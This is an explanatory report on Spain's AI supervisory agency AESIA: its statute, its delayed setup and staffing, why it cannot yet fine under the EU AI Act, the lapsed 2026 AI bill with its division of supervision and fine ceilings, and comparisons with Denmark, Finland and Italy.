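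AESIA can probably comply with Article 70 of the AI Act as long as its presidents stay out of individual cases. But the articles on governing bodies in its 2023 statute do not forbid them to intervene, and Article 13 of the statute lets the president issue directives. The AI Act also sets a higher standard for whoever supervises high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice. The supervisor must be a data protection authority or meet similar conditions of independence, and AESIA would probably not meet them under its current statute.

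AESIA's 2024 plan describes a larger council, with five more ministries represented. The digital ministry would hold five of the fourteen votes, but the government as a whole would remain in control. The State Secretariat would choose the outside expert itself, whereas under the statute two advisory bodies jointly propose that person. The plan also provides for a centre within AESIA that would certify high-risk systems. The centre is supposed to have "functional independence", but the agency would still be policing some products it had approved. By May 2025, the government had not amended the statute to match the plan.

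### A late start

The statute gave the government three months to set up the Governing Council, which was to appoint a director at its first meeting. The decree took effect on 3 September 2023, so the deadline fell in early December. The council was in place that month under Artigas, but it did not name Ignasi Belda Reig as director until June 2024, six months late.

The building was also late: under the decree, the city was to hand over La Terraza, in the Méndez Núñez gardens, when the government approved the statute in August 2023. The minister, José Luis Escrivá, and the mayor, Inés Rey, signed the transfer on 18 June 2024, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024). The agency still could not move in, and its staff started work in A Coruña in February 2025 in temporary premises, the Casa de Veeduría. AESIA was based in La Terraza by September 2026, when it received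 officials from Poland and Lithuania, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

AESIA's presidency passed to a new secretary of state twice before the staff had an office in the city. Belda was still signing as director in May 2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), but Alberto Gago had replaced him by September 2026 (Universidade da Coruña, *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns*, 2026). Belda served less than half of the five-year term that AESIA's plan had given directors.

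### Planned staff and money

The plan provided for 23 employees in 2023 and 41 from 2024. It put spending at €1.45 million for the rest of 2023, including about €598,000 for staff. For 2024 it budgeted €2,508,181 for staff and €2,491,819 for everything else. The 2024 figures total exactly €5 million, the amount parliament had set aside for AI supervision in the 2023 budget, so the planners may well have fitted the budget to the available money.

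These were forecasts. AESIA cannot have met the first, because the 23 employees included a director and it had none in 2023. The 2024 target was also ambitious, since AESIA only found its director halfway through that year.

Even fully staffed, the planned agency would have had few people to supervise AI. Of the 41 posts in the 2024 staffing table, 15 are in the two technical subdirectorates, 17 in the general secretariat and its divisions, and nine in the director's office. Elsewhere the plan describes a new subdirectorate for investigations and supervision, which would start with a head, one technical specialist and a secretary. The largest budget item outside salaries was €1.17 million for studies and technical work, so AESIA may have intended to pay outsiders for some of the expertise it lacked.

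Basing the agency in A Coruña made recruitment even harder. Many of the first employees were supposed to come from existing government posts and would have to move to Galicia. The plan included incentives to persuade them and a 2024 relocation budget of about €281,000, and it allowed for some refusals.

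## What AESIA can enforce and what it has done

In December 2026 AESIA had no power to fine anyone under the AI Act. The government had written a bill to give it that power, but parliament had not passed it before the election of 29 November. The agency can advise, publish guidance and ask companies to cooperate, and almost all of its publicly known work is of this kind.

### Why AESIA cannot fine

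Press reports disagree about AESIA's power to impose fines, and the legal texts support Público's account over El Plural's. According to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026), AESIA has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. Two months after that article, Público's *La IA irrumpe en la campaña del 29N sin una ley estatal* reported that EU rules applied directly to AI in the election campaign, but that Spain still lacked a law allowing it to penalise abuses.

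The August 2025 date comes from the AI Act, whose chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August. That was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities. Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines but requires each member state to lay down its own penalty rules. EU data protection law, by contrast, gives every data protection authority the power to fine directly.

Spain therefore needed a law of its own. The government acknowledged in the preamble to its 2026 AI bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), that only a rule with the rank of a law can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. AESIA's statute mentions inspections and penalties, but it is a royal decree and ranks too low to do these things.

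The government could have acted faster by decree-law, which has the rank of a law and takes effect at once, although Congress, the lower house, must ratify it within thirty days. Spain used one in July 2018 to make the EU's new data protection fines workable while parliament was still debating the full law. For the AI Act, the cabinet approved a first draft bill in March 2025, well before the EU deadline, but did not send a final version to parliament until May 2026.

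Article 25 of the Spanish constitution forbids penalising conduct that was not an infringement at the time. A company that used a banned AI system in 2026 and then stopped would therefore probably avoid an AI Act fine in Spain, even if parliament authorised such fines in 2027.

### What happened to the bill

Congress sent the bill to its economy and digital committee on 8 June 2026 and gave the parties until 30 June to propose amendments. In August, Congress's documentation service published a dossier on the bill for members. The bill got no further. On 5 October, Pedro Sánchez called a general election for 29 November. *Qué pasa con las leyes pendientes tras convocarse elecciones* (López-Carrasco, 2026) explains what this meant for pending laws.

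The AI bill lapsed when parliament dissolved, as government bills do. El Plural's *La herencia recibida del 29-N* (2026) counted fourteen proposals that would survive: two reforms of regional statutes, five other regional initiatives and seven citizens' initiatives. Europa Press' *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso* (2026) later counted thirteen, also all from regions or citizens.

A new government can send the same text back to parliament, change it or drop it. A bill that returns may still not pass. The film law, for example, lapsed in 2023 and again in 2026, according to elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026). Three provisions of the AI bill, on police use of biometrics and on elections, have the status of organic law and so need an absolute majority in Congress. The rest, including the power to fine, could pass with an ordinary majority.

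### Which powers AESIA can use now

AESIA can carry out the advisory part of its statute without a new law. It can train officials, publish guides, work with other countries' authorities and contact a company about a suspected breach. People can also send it complaints, although the single complaints desk the bill provided for does not exist in law.

It is less clear whether AESIA can enter a company's premises without consent or order a product off the market. The AI Act's rules on market surveillance have applied since August 2026, and AESIA's statute lets it carry out inspections where EU law provides for them. But under EU law on product checks, member states are supposed to give these powers to a named authority, and the lapsed bill was meant to do that. A company that refused an inspection would have a reasonable argument in court that AESIA lacked the power to carry it out. AESIA would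 probably do better to rely on cooperation until parliament acts.

Other Spanish authorities can still use their existing powers. The data protection agency, AEPD, can fine a company whose AI system misuses personal data, and the labour inspectorate can act if an employer's system breaks employment law. Neither can fine a provider for missing technical documentation or weak human oversight, because only the AI Act sets those requirements.

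### How the bill would divide supervision

The bill is still the best guide to what Spain's system might look like, because a new government would probably start from it. It gives AESIA a large share of the work, but far from all of it.

| Authority | Banned practices | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, reading emotions at work or school | Critical infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services, radio equipment, most emotion recognition, transparency duties |
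| AEPD and regional data protection authorities | Collecting faces in bulk for recognition databases, inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Migration and borders, most other biometric systems |
| General Council of the Judiciary, the judges' governing body | Predicting crime from profiling alone, live biometric identification by police in public | Policing and courts |
| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator, CNMV | None | Credit scoring by the financial firms they supervise |
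| Directorate-General for Insurance | None | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| Existing product authorities | None | AI in products such as machines, toys and medical devices |

AESIA would probably supervise only five of the twelve systems in the first sandbox: the two recruitment tools, the two critical infrastructure systems and the emergency call system. The AEPD would supervise facial recognition in crowds, or the judges' council would if the police used it. The medical device regulator would continue to supervise medical systems.

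Two clauses in the bill could increase AESIA's share of supervision. If a product authority reports that it lacks staff, money or expertise, AESIA takes over until that authority can do the work itself. AESIA also supervises anything the bill does not assign to another body, which would probably include a credit-scoring company that no financial regulator supervises. Both clauses prevent gaps in supervision, but they could leave a small agency with work that better-established regulators do not want.

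Under the bill, AESIA would chair a joint committee of supervisors and represent them in Brussels, but the committee's decisions would not bind the judges' council or independent authorities such as the AEPD. The government's slides for the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (La Moncloa, 2026), therefore overstate AESIA's position by calling it the "árbitro", or referee.

Anyone could complain about a suspected breach through AESIA, which would have ten working days to pass the complaint to the right authority. That authority could investigate, demand corrections, open penalty proceedings or close the case, giving reasons. A complainant would not become a party to the proceedings, so people harmed by a system would have little control over what happened after they complained.

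### The fines, with an example

The bill has four ceilings. For companies that are not small or medium-sized, the higher of the two figures applies:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice
- €15 million or 3% for failing to report a serious incident
- €7.5 million or 1% for serious infringements, which cover most duties of providers and deployers
- €500,000 or 0.5% for minor infringements, such as leaving the provider's contact details off a system

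A large company that sells a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, whichever is higher. With €1 billion in turnover, its maximum fine is €70 million. Small and medium-sized firms get the lower figure, so the maximum for a small company with €10 million in turnover is €700,000.

A company's maximum fine can depend as much on the size of its workforce as on its turnover. A firm with 250 employees is too big to count as medium-sized under the EU definition that the bill uses, so with a turnover of €10 million it could be fined up to €35 million, or three and a half years' sales. A fine that large is unlikely, because the authority must consider the company's size, the harm, any intent and the company's cooperation.

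A company could also get 25% off the proposed fine for admitting responsibility and another 25% off for paying early. Together, these reductions would cut the two maximum fines in the example to €35 million and €350,000. A company that then challenged the fine in court would have to pay back the discount.

The weakest part of the scheme is the ceiling for serious infringements. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches by providers and deployers, including selling a high-risk system that does not meet the requirements. The bill caps fines for these breaches at €7.5 million or 1%. Its preamble presents the ceilings as matching the Act's, but while they match for breaches of the bans, they do not for most high-risk duties. The Commission could well object if a new government kept these figures.

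Authorities could also order a system to be withdrawn or disconnected in cases of banned practices or serious incidents. They would have up to eighteen months to decide a serious case. Even if a law took effect early in 2027, the first large fine might not come until 2028.

### Public bodies and new sandboxes

Public bodies would not pay fines. The supervisor would declare the infringement, issue a warning and order corrections, and individual officials could face disciplinary proceedings. A police force that scanned faces in a crowd without authorisation would therefore receive a warning for a practice for which a company could be fined €35 million or more.

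The AI Act lets member states make this choice, and Spain already treats public bodies the same way under data protection law. The approach is defensible because a fine would mostly move public money from one budget to another. But it makes publicity and political pressure more important, both of which depend on people knowing which systems the state uses.

The bill would only partly help with that. Central government bodies would have to list the AI systems involved in their electronic procedures and appoint an AI delegate to oversee compliance. The list would leave out systems for defence, national security, cybersecurity and detecting benefit fraud, and it would disclose little about systems that select taxpayers for inspection. Regional and local governments would not have to take part.

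The bill put AESIA in charge of the sandbox that the AI Act requires. Other supervisors could open additional sandboxes in their own fields if they showed they had the resources. Each would have to publish annual reports, an improvement on the first sandbox, whose final report has not appeared. The bill would also have repealed the 2023 sandbox decree, which expired anyway in November 2026 at the end of its 36-month term. That left Spain without specific national sandbox rules, although the AI Act's own provisions still apply.

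The government also conceded that AESIA's legal form needed to change. Within six months of the law taking effect, the government would have had to propose rules making the agency fully independent, with protection from outside instructions, fixed terms for its managers and limited grounds for dismissing them. Until those rules were in force, AESIA would not have supervised AI systems designed to influence elections.

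### Objections to the bill

In June 2026, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried Spain's highest data protection authority, and quoted a warning that society "must be vigilant". The government did not respond to that concern in the bill's preamble. It explained only why it had given the AEPD borders, citing the Act's independence requirement, and biometrics, citing the agency's expertise. Neither reason explains why police systems, which also fall under the independence requirement, should go to the judges' council instead.

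CERMI, which represents people with disabilities, asked the parliamentary groups to change the planned AI law so that complaints procedures and explanations of algorithmic decisions would be accessible to everyone and disability organisations would have a part in AESIA's governance, according to El Derecho's *El CERMI reclama que la futura ley de IA garantice los derechos* (2026). It also wanted enforceable rules against systems that penalise people for moving, speaking or behaving in unusual ways. Such rules could matter in recruitment, where a video interview tool might mark down a candidate with a speech impairment. Parliament dissolved before it could adopt any of these proposals.

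### What the EU postponed

The EU reduced AESIA's immediate workload in July 2026 by postponing some duties under the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the duties for uses on the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

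The amendments also banned "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Spanish government had presented this part of the Omnibus as a Spanish initiative, but its own bill would not have been enough to punish such apps, because the bill's article on banned practices covers only the eight original bans. A new government would need to add the new ban.

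*El Ómnibus no frena la regulación IA* (Acerete Hernández, 2026) argues that relief at the postponement was premature. That is right about the original bans, which already applied, and about the transparency duties that began in August 2026, such as labelling deepfakes. AESIA could be supervising these rules now. The postponement gives Spain another year to prepare for high-risk systems, but it does not excuse the lack of penalties for practices that the EU considers too dangerous to allow.

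### AESIA's record so far

As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known AESIA fines, inspections, or orders to correct or withdraw a system, and no public figures for complaints. This does not prove that the agency did nothing, since some informal contacts with companies may have stayed confidential. The lack of known fines, however, has a fairly simple legal explanation.

AESIA's visible output is guidance and cooperation. It published the sandbox's technical guides in December 2025. In September 2026 it advised visiting officials from Poland and Lithuania and was preparing joint projects with the University of A Coruña. The visits suggest that other governments saw Spain's experience of building an agency as useful, but they are weak evidence that AESIA can supervise companies.

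### Denmark, Finland and Italy

Denmark moved faster than Spain and did much less to build new institutions. Its parliament passed a supplementary AI law in May 2025, which took effect on 2 August, the EU deadline. The law put three existing bodies in charge of supervising the banned practices: the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection agency and the courts administration.

Finland's law on the supervision of AI systems took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the deadline. It divided supervision among existing authorities, with the transport and communications agency, Traficom, as coordinator. A separate board decides on the larger fines.

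Italy's situation is closer to Spain's. Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, made the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. Italy had named authorities within about two months of the deadline, but the law left much of the detail on penalties to later government decrees. Spain had approved AESIA's statute two years before Italy passed that law, but by December 2026 it had not finished formally dividing up supervision or given the agency the power to fine.
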